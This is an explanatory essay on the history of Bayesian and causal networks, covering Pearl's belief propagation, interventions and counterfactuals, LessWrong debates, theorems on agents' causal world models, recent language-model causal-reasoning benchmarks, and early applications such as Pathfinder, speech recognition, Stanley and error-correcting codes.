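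1. From "killer" to "last holder". The testimony so far makes the suspects 80%, 10% and 10% likely to be the killer. The probability that the first suspect held the weapon last is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 66%, and it is 17% for each of the others.
2. From the report to "last holder". The laboratory rates how well the prints fit each suspect, at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying these by 66%, 17% and 17%, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives 74%, 14% and 12%.
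3. From "last holder" to "killer". This message contains only what the report contributed. For the first suspect it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, and for the others it is 0.61 and 0.54. Multiplying by the original 80%, 10% and 10% and rescaling makes the first suspect 84% likely to be the killer.
4. From the alibi to "killer". The first suspect produces an alibi that is ten times as likely if he is innocent, so the message is 0.1, 1 and 1. The suspects are now 34%, 35% and 31% likely to be the killer. (Pearl's paper prints 40% for the first suspect because of a slip in the multiplication.)
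5. From "killer" to "last holder" again. The new message combines the testimony and the alibi but leaves out the report, which came from that side. It predicts 30%, 35% and 35%, and combining this with the report gives 38%, 34% and 28%.

If the last message had contained everything known about the killer, the network would have counted the report twice and put the probability that the first suspect held the weapon last at 43% instead of 38%.

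Each variable updates using only its own table and the latest messages from its neighbours. The variables can all update at once and in any order, and the time needed grows with the length of the longest path through the graph. Pearl's first version required every variable to have at most one parent. By 1986 he had extended it to variables with several parents, such as the alarm, as long as there is only one path between any two variables.

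In *Fake Causality*, Yudkowsky used the two directions of inference to explain a mistake in the history of chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. By his account, they would watch a flame go out in a closed container and only then explain that the air was full of phlogiston. They used the effect as evidence for a supposed cause, then counted the same effect as a successful prediction. He wrote that a properly designed AI "would notice the problem instantly", just by keeping track of its evidence correctly.

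Readers replied that phlogiston theory did make a prediction, that things lose weight when they burn, and that chemists turned against it partly because metals gain weight when they rust. One added that the chemists had the wrong model, which doesn't show that they updated it incorrectly. This is a good objection, because correct updating would have stopped them from counting the same flame as evidence twice but would not have given them the idea of oxygen.

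### Graphs with loops

Belief propagation can go wrong when more than one path connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. In another of Pearl's examples, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both can wet the pavement. Evidence about the pavement can pass to "rain", then to "season", then to "sprinkler" and back to the pavement, where it looks like new evidence. Soldiers counting themselves in a circle would have the same problem, because nobody is at the front and the count would grow with every lap. Pearl warned that the messages might circulate forever and never settle on the right answer.

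Robin Hanson raised the problem of handling graphs with loops in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Fake Causality*, which had not mentioned it. Hanson needed a method for such graphs for his work on prediction markets, and pointed out that the general problem is provably hard. One reply suggested that people can break most real causal models into manageable pieces, but that a good general method would amount to solving "the problem of modeling reality itself".

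One way to break a loop in the graph is to fix the value of one of its variables. If the season is set to summer, no information can pass between "rain" and "sprinkler" through "season", so ordinary message passing works. A program can run it once for each season and average the results, weighting each season by its probability given the evidence. The number of runs doubles with every yes-or-no variable the program has to fix, so ten of them require 1,024 runs. Alternatively, a programmer can merge "rain" and "sprinkler" into one variable with four values. Pearl thought this worked well for small loops but required huge tables once a merged variable combined more than three or four others.

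### The scope of the proof

In *The Nature of Logic*, Yudkowsky credited Bayesian networks with local, parallel and provably correct updating only when the graph has no loops.

Even there, the proof covers only the step from the graph and its tables to the answers, not the graph itself. Russell and Norvig mention that neighbours who have felt an earthquake might not bother to phone about an alarm. If so, a network with no arrow from the earthquake to the phone calls would process every message correctly and still give the owner a wrong probability.

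Yudkowsky's complaint about the program that proved Socrates mortal applies here too. Someone had to decide that burglaries, earthquakes and alarms were worth distinguishing, and to recognise each of them when it happened. Pearl began to address this problem in the second half of his 1986 paper, on hidden causes. He showed that if a tree of such causes accounts for the observed variables, a program can reconstruct the tree from the dependencies between pairs of those variables. But people still have to choose and measure the variables, and many sets of variables don't fit any such tree.

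## What do causal networks add, and can neural networks learn it without them?

A Bayesian network can correctly answer every question about observations and still mislead someone who wants to know what an intervention would do. Russell and Norvig's reordered alarm network, which starts with the neighbours' phone calls, represents the same probabilities as the original. But anyone who read its arrows as causes would expect disconnecting John's phone to prevent burglaries. In a causal network the arrows do represent causes, so it can also be used to predict the effects of interventions.

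### Seeing and doing

When the owner hears the alarm, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 37%. If the owner sets off the alarm by pressing the test button instead, the probability of a burglary stays at 0.1%. The probability that John phones is 90% either way.

Pearl writes the button press as do(alarm = ringing). To work out its effects, a program cuts every arrow into "alarm", sets the alarm to ringing, and leaves the rest of the network alone. In the formula for the whole network, the factor for the alarm disappears:

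P(B, E, J, M | do(A)) = P(B) × P(E) × P(J | A) × P(M | A)

The missing factor is P(A | B, E), the probability of an alarm given its usual causes. Without this factor, a ringing alarm is no longer evidence about burglars, but it still affects the neighbours.

The difference between seeing and doing matters most when something influences both an action and its result. The standard example comes from a 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments by C. R. Charig and colleagues. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was a less invasive operation through a small puncture.

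| | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment B had a higher success rate overall, but treatment A did better with both small and large kidney stones. Doctors had used A on most of the large stones, which are harder to treat with either method. Stone size therefore affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of success.

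To find out what would happen if every patient received the same treatment, one cuts the arrow from "size" to "treatment". Each size then counts according to its share of all the patients, whichever treatment they had:

P(success | do(treatment)) = sum over sizes of P(success | treatment, size) × P(size)

Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% large ones. Weighting each treatment's success rates by these shares gives 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49, or about 83%, for A. For B, it gives 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49, or about 78%, so the adjustment reverses the ranking.

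Adjusting for stone size is only correct if stone size is the only common cause of treatment and success. If surgeons also kept the frailest patients away from open surgery, the adjusted figures would still make A look better than it is. In other cases, adjusting is a mistake. Suppose the rows of the table showed low and high blood pressure after the operation, and the treatments worked partly by changing blood pressure. Adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect the doctors wanted to measure, and the unadjusted 78% and 83% would be the right figures. The numbers could be identical in both cases, so a statistician has to know what causes what to choose the right calculation. A causal network is a way of writing that knowledge down.

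### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation:

- **Association.** How often did A succeed among the patients who received it? The records answer this directly: 78%.
- **Intervention.** How often would A succeed if every patient received it? The answer is 83%, if stone size is the only common cause.
- **Counterfactual.** A patient with a large stone received B, and it failed. Would A have worked for this patient?

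Even a perfect experiment may not answer the last of these questions. Suppose a large randomised trial confirmed that, out of every 100 patients with large stones, A cures 73 and B cures 69. If A cures everyone whom B would cure, it would help only 4 of the 31 patients for whom B fails, or 13%. But A might instead cure all 31 of them, along with 42 of the others. The trial result is consistent with both possibilities, because no patient can receive each treatment from the same starting point.

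To answer such questions, Pearl replaces the tables of probabilities with equations that include unobserved influences, such as the hardness of a stone. A program estimates those influences from what actually happened, changes the treatment, and recalculates the result. Pearl told causaLens, a company that sells causal software, that a causal model is a "parsimonious representation of a world model" that can generate answers to questions.

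### Two essays on cause and effect

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Causality* (May 2008) used Pearl's ideas to define the direction of cause and effect without mentioning time. Suppose two quantities on the left affect two in the middle, which affect two on the right. Someone who knows both left-hand quantities learns nothing about one middle quantity from the other, because chance affects each separately. Someone who knows only the right-hand quantities does learn something, because the middle two are joint causes of what is on the right, like the burglary and the earthquake. If the pattern is reversed, causes run from right to left.

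A commenter answered with an example in which a man spends the money in two bank accounts on two windows of equal mass, and vandals then break them, so that some of the glass falls indoors and some outdoors. The bank balances don't determine the mass of either window, because the price of glass varies, but the mass of one window gives the mass of the other. The two heaps of broken glass together determine both masses, so once the heaps are known, neither mass adds information about the other. By Yudkowsky's test, the broken glass therefore caused the bank balances. Another reader called this cheating, since the windows always match. The actual fault is that the left-hand side omits the price of glass, a common cause of the two masses. Including the price removes the wrong answer, but the test then gives no causal direction.

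Yudkowsky's *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (2012) is a fuller introduction. It analyses an invented survey of about 420,000 people, which records whether they are overweight, exercise and use the website Reddit. Of those who exercise, 10% are overweight, compared with 28% of those who don't. Yudkowsky concluded that weight and Reddit use both affect exercise and that exercise affects neither, although the obvious explanation is that exercise keeps people thin. About 14% of people use Reddit, whether or not they are overweight. If exercise reduced both weight and Reddit use, the overweight should use Reddit more, because they exercise less. Among people who exercise, however, 6% of the overweight use Reddit, compared with 12% of the rest, which is the pattern of a collider.

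This result is striking because it gets a causal conclusion from a survey in which nobody changed anything, but it depends on strong assumptions. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that a gene might cause both excess weight and a dislike of exercise. One reader pointed out that weight and exercise may affect each other over time, which a graph without cycles can't represent unless it has separate variables for each week. Another corrected Yudkowsky's statement that causal models are also known as Bayesian networks, since the arrows of a Bayesian network need not stand for causes. *A Bayesian Explanation of Causal Models*, a later LessWrong post, criticised the essay for spending most of its length on how to extract a model from data.

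### The charge of curve fitting

In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, Pearl put deep learning on the lowest level of the ladder. Pearl argued that a neural network fits a curve to observations, and that no amount of curve fitting can show what would happen if someone acted. The criticism still circulates. Afifi-Sabet (2026) featured Pearl's remark that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence" in *QOTD*, the website TechRadar's quote-of-the-day column.

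The charge has a mathematical basis, which an example from Yudkowsky's 2012 essay illustrates. Suppose a state has an earthquake in 10% of years, a recession in 20% and both in 8%. If earthquakes cause recessions, the state would still have earthquakes in 10% of years if its government prevented every recession. If recessions caused earthquakes, preventing every recession would reduce that to 2.5%, the present rate in years without a recession. The records fit both explanations equally well, no matter how many years they cover.

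Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this situation is normal. As *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises the theorem, perfect answers to all observational questions are almost always not enough to answer all interventional ones. Observations can still answer some interventional questions, and they can answer more if we make assumptions about the graph.

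The theorem limits every learner. A program that builds a causal network from the earthquake records also can't determine which way the arrow runs unless a person specifies it. The theorem therefore counts against neural networks only if they learn from passive observations alone.

Language models' training text includes reports of experiments, instructions, accidents and arguments about causes. A network trained only on the 700 kidney-stone records could not determine whether to adjust for stone size, but one trained on statistics textbooks can learn from them that it should. Pearl accepted this in an interview with Mackenzie for Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, saying that people can learn a lot about causes from books. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong post, quotes his main concession, that the restrictions of the ladder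 "do not hold anymore because the data is text". *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl* summarises a 2024 interview in which Pearl again said that language models can learn from the causal models in what people write.

This is a large but incomplete retreat from Pearl's 2018 position. He also told Mackenzie that people, unlike language models, have an innate causal template, which they update. The philosophers Wu and Yu take a similar view in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, arguing that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but not the theory of causal models or the idea of equipping machines with it.

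Learning by trial and error also avoids the theorem's limit, because a program that acts collects the results of interventions. Pearl placed such programs at "level one and three-fourths". In Pearl's view, a program that has played many games of chess can compare two moves it has tried, but can infer nothing about a third, or about the effect of combining two actions. Taken literally, this is wrong about neural chess programs, which routinely evaluate moves in positions new to them. Pearl's claim that such guesses come with no guarantee is more defensible.

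### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, asked what an agent would have to know in order to have a guarantee. They assumed the following:

- A causal network describes the environment. Each variable has finitely many values, and the network includes all common causes.
- The agent makes a single decision, which does not alter anything in the environment that affects its reward. Diagnosing a patient fits this description, but steering a robot does not.
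- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent chooses well after every "local" change, meaning one that resets a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred.

They proved that, for almost all such environments, an observer could reconstruct the causal network from the agent's decisions alone. The network covers everything that influences the reward, including variables the agent never sees. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causes.

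The proof uses the points at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for correctly predicting whether the burglar alarm will ring. A tester announces that an actor will stage a burglary with probability q, and that otherwise someone will disconnect the alarm. If a burglary sets off the alarm 94% of the time, the agent should bet that it will ring once q exceeds about 53%, because q × 0.94 is then more than one half. If the tester sees the agent switch at that point, the tester can calculate the 94%. If the tester instead forces the alarm to ring and the agent's bets about burglaries don't change, there is no arrow from "alarm" to "burglary".

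This result supports part of what each side believed. Pearl was right that dependable action in changing conditions requires causal knowledge. But the proof holds for any agent, whatever its design or training, so nobody has to build the causal network in. However, the proof assumes extreme robustness, and no existing system has shown anything close to it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent still can't learn a causal model if its training data aren't enough to determine one. They expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation".

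Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that act repeatedly. Here the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules don't change and in which it can get from any state to any other. It must be able to pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most:

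√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an even chance and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points if n is 51 and about 5 if n is 201. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it picks as more achievable. The team tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

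Rodney Brooks had argued that an intelligent robot needs no model of the world, because the world is its own best model. The theorem contradicts this for agents that can reach many distant goals, but the same paper proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. An agent can also reach new goals in a familiar environment without full causal knowledge. If two quantities always change in the same step, the agent can plan just as well without knowing which of them affects the other. It needs to know this only if something interferes with one of them.

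### Testing language models

A language model that answers a causal question correctly may have worked out the answer or may have read it. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by making models do experiments. In the main test, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has fallen, and the model has 15 experiments to find a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls and read 26 signals. These have realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so remembered facts about greenhouses are of little use. A fix counts as working if it recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

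GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53% of cases. It also explained the cause adequately in 43%, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Results varied greatly with the kind of problem:

| Problem | Repaired by GPT-6 Astra | Repaired by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 65% |
| A control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% | 72% |
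| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 3% |
| Two separate causes each need a remedy | 6% | 2% |
| A remedy helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% |

The GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction about 90% of the time, but then often failed to find the right dose or to add a second control. Part of the difficulty was that each model saw only its latest result and its own notes. When Astra could see the full history, its rate of repairing and explaining rose from 41% to 56%.

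Explicit causal methods did no better. A program that inferred a causal graph from the data and then ran tests repaired 46% of the systems, while a simple script that tried the controls in order of their correlation with the outcome repaired about half. On a separate set of questions that specified which effect or decision to investigate, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% and a specialised causal-learning program scored 96%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on those questions but repaired almost none of the systems, so a model can evidently answer causal questions well without being able to work out which ones to ask.

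Written tests are harder to interpret. The best known is CLadder, a program released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels. Each question includes a description of a causal graph and some probabilities. Early models scored little better than chance, and recent ones regularly exceed 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues argue that this progress is probably an illusion. They generated 9,866 new questions and found that a simple statistical classifier could reach 87% from superficial features of the wording and numbers. For example, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many of the questions.

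They then removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. On CounterBench, a similar test from another group, leading models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than random guessing.

The missing graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sensible person who wasn't told of a common cause might assume there was none, and would often be right. The failure on CounterBench is stronger evidence, but it is harder to explain. The classifier trained on CLadder's surface patterns scored 79% on CounterBench, so the language models had not learned the same patterns from CLadder.

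Other tests from 2026 suggest that models handle causes best when the answer is stated or expected:

- *METER* (2026) asked about causes within a given passage. Gemini 3 Pro identified 93.5% of the causal relations, close to the human average of 95.8%. On counterfactual questions, people scored 91%, while one of the better reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-Thinking, scored 72.5%.
- *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) used 40 real policies whose effects researchers had measured. Models did worse where the measured effect was counter-intuitive, and asking them to reason step by step did not reliably overcome their first guess.
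- *The Illusion of What If* (2026) set open-ended questions about how events would have unfolded differently. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all the models fell well short, and they did better on science and technology than on other subjects.

*Causal Parrots* (Matej Zečević and colleagues, 2023) had argued that language models repeat causal statements from their training text without any causal understanding. That fits the errors about counter-intuitive policies well, but it does not explain how GPT-6 Astra repaired half of the systems in ACED, since nobody had written down what caused their faults.

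## What could graphical models do before 2012, and what limited them?

When Yudkowsky recommended Bayesian networks in 2008, people had been using them and other graphical models for years in medicine, telecommunications, speech recognition and robotics. The models worked best where experts could supply most of the structure and where the graph had a convenient shape.

### Diagnosing lymph nodes

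Pathfinder helped pathologists identify diseases from lymph node slices viewed under a microscope. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the program. Both covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 visible features, and both assumed that a lymph node has exactly one disease. This assumption was reasonable because two diseases almost never occur in the same part of a node. Without it, the program would have had to consider about 10¹⁸ possible combinations of 60 diseases.

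The simpler version assumed that the features were independent of each other once the disease was known, which was often false. In certain diseases, for example, tissue with many follicles is much more likely to have damaged sinuses, but the program counted these two related signs as separate evidence. The second version represented such links in a Bayesian network. Drawing the graph took about 35 hours. The network's tables held 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani, the team's expert pathologist, had to estimate 13,736 of them, and software calculated the rest from those.

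Another pathologist then entered the features she saw in 53 cases that other doctors had referred because they were difficult. The network chose the reference diagnosis in 50 cases, and the simpler version did so in 47. The reference was Nathwani's opinion, which he based on the same list of features. The test therefore showed that the network had captured his judgement well, but it could not show that the network was better than he was, or how often either diagnosed the patient correctly.

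Unexpectedly, much of the improvement came from Nathwani making better estimates. Heckerman and Nathwani examined 12 cases in which Nathwani had rated the network's answer much higher. The links between features helped in eight, but in five of those eight, the pathologist had not reported any linked features. Nathwani's estimates had improved because the network let him consider a feature separately for each value of another, instead of averaging over those values in his head.

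### Speech as a hidden chain

From the 1980s until about 2012, most speech recognisers used hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a Bayesian network with a chain of latent variables, one for each moment. In a speech recogniser, each latent variable stands for part of a speech sound. Each variable depends only on the one before it and has an arrow to the slice of sound recorded at that moment.

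Suppose there are 40 possible sounds and the recogniser divides each second into 100 slices. One second of speech then has 40¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁰, possible sequences of sounds. Because the graph has no loops, belief propagation can still calculate the exact probability of each sound at each moment. At every step it combines only 40 current possibilities with 40 previous ones, which takes about 160,000 multiplications for the whole second. McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, pointed out that engineers had discovered the same procedure in the 1960s, independently of Pearl.

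By the late 1990s, models of this kind had made dictation software a commercial product. They did much worse on ordinary conversation. In 2011, a conventional system trained on about 300 hours of telephone calls still got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. One weakness was their assumption that each slice of sound depends only on the current speech sound. A strong accent or a noisy line affects every slice of a call, so the model counted the same distortion as new evidence a hundred times a second.

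### Stanley in the desert

The robot car Stanley tracked its own position with a Kalman filter, a similar chain with continuous quantities in place of speech sounds. The best robot in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge covered only 7.3 miles, according to Thrun's *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. In 2005, Stanley completed the 132-mile desert course in just under seven hours and won. Four other cars also finished.

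In *Selling Nonapples*, Yudkowsky recalled Thrun saying that the key was to combine probabilistic information from many sensors in a common representation. *Stanley*, the team's own paper (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), partly supports this. The Kalman filter combined readings from satellite navigation, motion sensors and the wheels a hundred times a second to estimate 15 quantities, such as the car's position and speed. When the satellite signal failed for up to two minutes, the position error was usually on the order of centimetres.

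Stanley kept separate maps for its lasers and its camera rather than combining its sensors in this way to judge the ground ahead. It could use the camera's map to slow down but not to steer. The team did not use the radar in the race because its software kept causing trouble.

The laser map used probability for a different reason, to avoid mistaking measurement errors for obstacles. Stanley looked for pairs of nearby points whose heights differed by more than about 15 centimetres. The lasers pointed up to 30 metres ahead, where an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts a point by about 26 centimetres. A simple height test therefore classified 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles, and some of these false obstacles could force the car off the road. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two measurements, so they modelled this drift and had Stanley mark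 an obstacle only if a real height difference was probable enough. Together with tuning on examples, this reduced the rate of false alarms to 0.002%.

The examples came from a person driving only over clear ground. The software labelled the car's track as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the thresholds and noise levels in the laser test to fit. Stanley also learned from a human driver how much to slow down after a bump. During the race, it kept learning what the road looked like from a patch that the lasers had found safe, and searched the camera image for similar colours further ahead. Without the camera, Stanley could not have gone faster than 25 miles per hour. The team estimated that it would have taken about 11 minutes longer and might have lost.

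Thrun and colleagues credited "the pervasive use of machine learning" and extensive testing for much of Stanley's success. Yudkowsky left the learning out of his recollection, as the commenter Venu pointed out at the time. But Stanley learned only a few thresholds, noise levels and colours. Engineers had already defined an obstacle as a difference in height and a road as a patch of similar colour, so Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

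The car, Stanley, also complicates Yudkowsky's contrast with Brooks. Its software had about 30 modules that ran at their own pace with no central process in charge, the asynchronous design that Yudkowsky had called a protest rather than a plan. But Stanley's designers made up for the missing order by time-stamping every piece of data, and the car had maps and a planner.

### Topics in text

Latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, finds topics in a collection of unlabelled documents. The model assumes that a writer produces each word by picking a topic at random, in proportions particular to the document, and then picking a word at random from that topic's vocabulary. An article about a school budget might be 60% education and 40% finance. A program has to infer the topics and proportions from the words alone.

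In one test, Blei and colleagues replaced the thousands of word counts for each news article with the proportions of 50 topics. A standard classifier sorted the articles about as well with these proportions as with all the words, and often better. Historians and social scientists later used topic models to explore archives too large to read.

However, the model ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It also does not represent what a topic means. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues inserted an unrelated word into lists of words from the same topic and asked people to spot it. They found that models that predicted new text better sometimes produced topics that made less sense to people.

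### Decoding a noisy signal

Error-correcting codes were the most impressive success, and billions of phones now use them. A transmitter adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. In a parity-check code, each of several groups of bits must contain an even number of ones. Suppose a group has three bits, and the receiver is 90% sure that the first is a 1 and 80% sure that the second is a 0. The third bit then has a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, chance of being a 1. If the signal received for the third bit suggested a 0 with 60% probability, combining the two pieces of evidence makes it 65% likely to be a 1. Each bit belongs to several groups, so the receiver repeats these updates across the groups until its estimates settle.

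Belief propagation was used to decode error-correcting codes, even though Pearl had warned that it might fail on graphs with loops, and the graphs of these codes are full of them. Robert Gallager had invented the method for parity-check codes in the early 1960s, long before Pearl's work. In 1993, Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced turbo codes, which combine two weak codes whose decoders exchange probabilities. McEliece and colleagues showed that the turbo decoder was also Pearl's algorithm, but they could not explain why it worked so well, and noted that in some cases the messages never settled.

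Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001) improved the design of Gallager's parity-check codes in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes within 0.0045 dB*. In simulations, their code needed less than 1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum for any code of that kind. Turbo codes carried data on 3G and 4G phones, and parity-check codes replaced them in 5G, according to Shao (2021). MathWorks' *NR LDPC Decoder*, a component for designing 5G receivers, still uses a form of belief propagation.

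Engineers designed the code themselves, so unlike doctors and roboticists, they knew the graph exactly and could choose one that suited the algorithm.

### Why exact inference is hard

In 1990, the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every network would also solve a huge family of puzzles for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, use a construction that shows why. Applied to the puzzle of colouring a map, it works as follows:

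1. Give each country one of three colours at random.
2. For each border, add a variable that is true if the two countries have different colours.
3. Add further variables that combine these, ending in one that is true only if every border variable is true.

The last variable has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when three colours are enough for the map. A method that always computed this probability quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, however large the map.

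In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the answer is also NP-hard if the error must be below 50 percentage points for every network and all possible evidence. A program could guarantee an error of no more than 50 points by always answering "50%".

These theorems concern the worst case, and many networks are much easier. The difficulty depends mostly on a property of the graph called treewidth. To calculate a probability, a program can remove the other variables one at a time by summing over their values. Each time, it has to create a table showing how the removed variable's neighbours now depend on each other, with an entry for every combination of their values. It then treats those neighbours as connected, just as it treats two parents of the same variable as connected from the start. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when the program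 removes it, using the best possible order.

A simple chain has a treewidth of 1. In a 10 by 10 grid of yes-or-no variables, each connected to those beside, above and below it, the program can work from left to right. The finished part borders the rest along ten variables, so the tables need about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries. For a 100 by 100 grid, the size of a thumbnail image in pixels, they need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. A computer that processed a billion billion entries a second would take 40,000 years to go through one such table.

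The time for exact inference grows in proportion to the size of the network but exponentially with its treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, that no general algorithm can avoid this. They mention that designers usually try to give each variable few parents, which helps but doesn't guarantee a low treewidth. If all the arrows in the grid run right or down, no variable has more than two parents, but the treewidth still grows with the grid.

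The standard exact method would need a table with about 10⁴⁹³² entries to decode the original turbo codes, because it would have to handle 16,384 bits together. Phones could decode turbo codes only because an approximation without any guarantee happened to work.

### Sampling and variational inference

According to Bayesian Programming's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, the only solution is to simplify the problem. Researchers mostly did this in two ways.

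Monte Carlo sampling replaces the sum over all possibilities with a count of random examples. For the burglar alarm, a program could simulate a million nights and keep only the 2,500 or so on which the alarm rang. Each further piece of evidence would leave fewer. Programs therefore often use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from any state that fits the evidence and repeatedly redraws one variable at random, given the current values of the others. In the long run, each state appears with a frequency equal to its posterior probability.

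Sampling can be slow, and it is hard to know when to stop. Even with independent samples, one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples. The samples may also be far from independent. Suppose two switches are equally likely to be both on or both off, and disagree only once in 10,000 cases. A program that starts with both on and redraws one at a time will typically go through thousands of steps before either changes. If stopped after a thousand steps, it will probably report a 100% chance that the first switch is on, when the correct probability is 50%.

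Variational inference instead searches for a simple distribution, q, that is as close as possible to the true posterior. In the commonest version, q treats all the unknown variables as independent. The method uses the following identity, in which the gap measures how far q is from the posterior and is never negative:

log P(evidence) = bound(q) + gap(q, posterior)

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising the bound shrinks the gap. A program can calculate the bound without knowing the posterior and raise it step by step, much as gradient descent lowers an error. This method is usually much faster than sampling. Blei and colleagues used it to fit their topic model, while other researchers fitted the same model by sampling.

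The answer from variational inference can be no better than the family of distributions the programmer chose. For example, suppose two switches can be both on or both off, but never one of each. No distribution that treats the switches as independent can represent this. The closest one, by the usual measure, makes both almost certainly on or both almost certainly off. Sampling would eventually correct this mistake, but variational inference will not without a richer family, however long it runs.

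### What people had to supply

Inference takes the graph as given, and learning the graph from data was harder still. Three variables can form 25 Bayesian networks, and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸. David Chickering proved in the 1990s that finding the network that best fits the data is NP-hard, even when each variable has at most two parents.

Latent variables add another difficulty. A program can fill in the tables by counting if the data include every variable. But if some are hidden, it has to alternate between inferring their values for every example and updating the tables, so it repeats the slow inference step many times. This process can also settle on a poor solution, and someone still has to decide how many hidden variables there are.

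Pathfinder shows what happens when one is missing. The disease necrotizing lymphadenitis has two subtypes. One always shows dead tissue and sometimes large numbers of plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The other may show no dead tissue but never has large numbers of plasma cells. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore rules out both. The first version of Pathfinder did not distinguish the subtypes, so it did not rule out the disease. Heckerman and Nathwani corrected this by adding the subtypes.

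People also made large networks manageable by assuming that causes act separately. If ten diseases can each cause a fever, a full table needs 1,024 entries, one for every combination of diseases. If each disease has its own independent chance of causing the fever, ten numbers are enough. In CPCS, a medical network from 1994, simplifications of this kind reduced about 134 million parameters to 8,254, according to lecture slides by Koller.

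The main limit was that people chose the features. Speech engineers summarised each slice of sound in a few dozen numbers, using a formula based on human hearing. Pathfinder relied on a pathologist to report what they saw under the microscope. In a separate study, Heckerman and colleagues compared its diagnoses with the patients' true diseases. A non-specialist's mistakes in recognising features hid any difference between the full Bayesian network and the version that ignored links between features.

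## How did deep learning overtake graphical models?

In March 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Judea Pearl its Turing Award. *ACM Names Judea Pearl 2011 Turing Award Winner* (Gianchandani, 2012), a reprint of the announcement, describes his work as "the standard method for handling uncertainty in computer systems". That autumn a neural network won the main competition in image recognition by a wide margin. Over the next few years neural networks also replaced the leading probabilistic systems for speech and translation, even though a graphical model had helped to start the neural network revival.

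### Deep belief networks

Hinton (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, pointed out that if neurons are latent variables, the human visual system is a graphical model with billions of variables. The algorithms of the time could not learn models close to that size. One obstacle was "explaining away", the effect in which, after a burglar alarm goes off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

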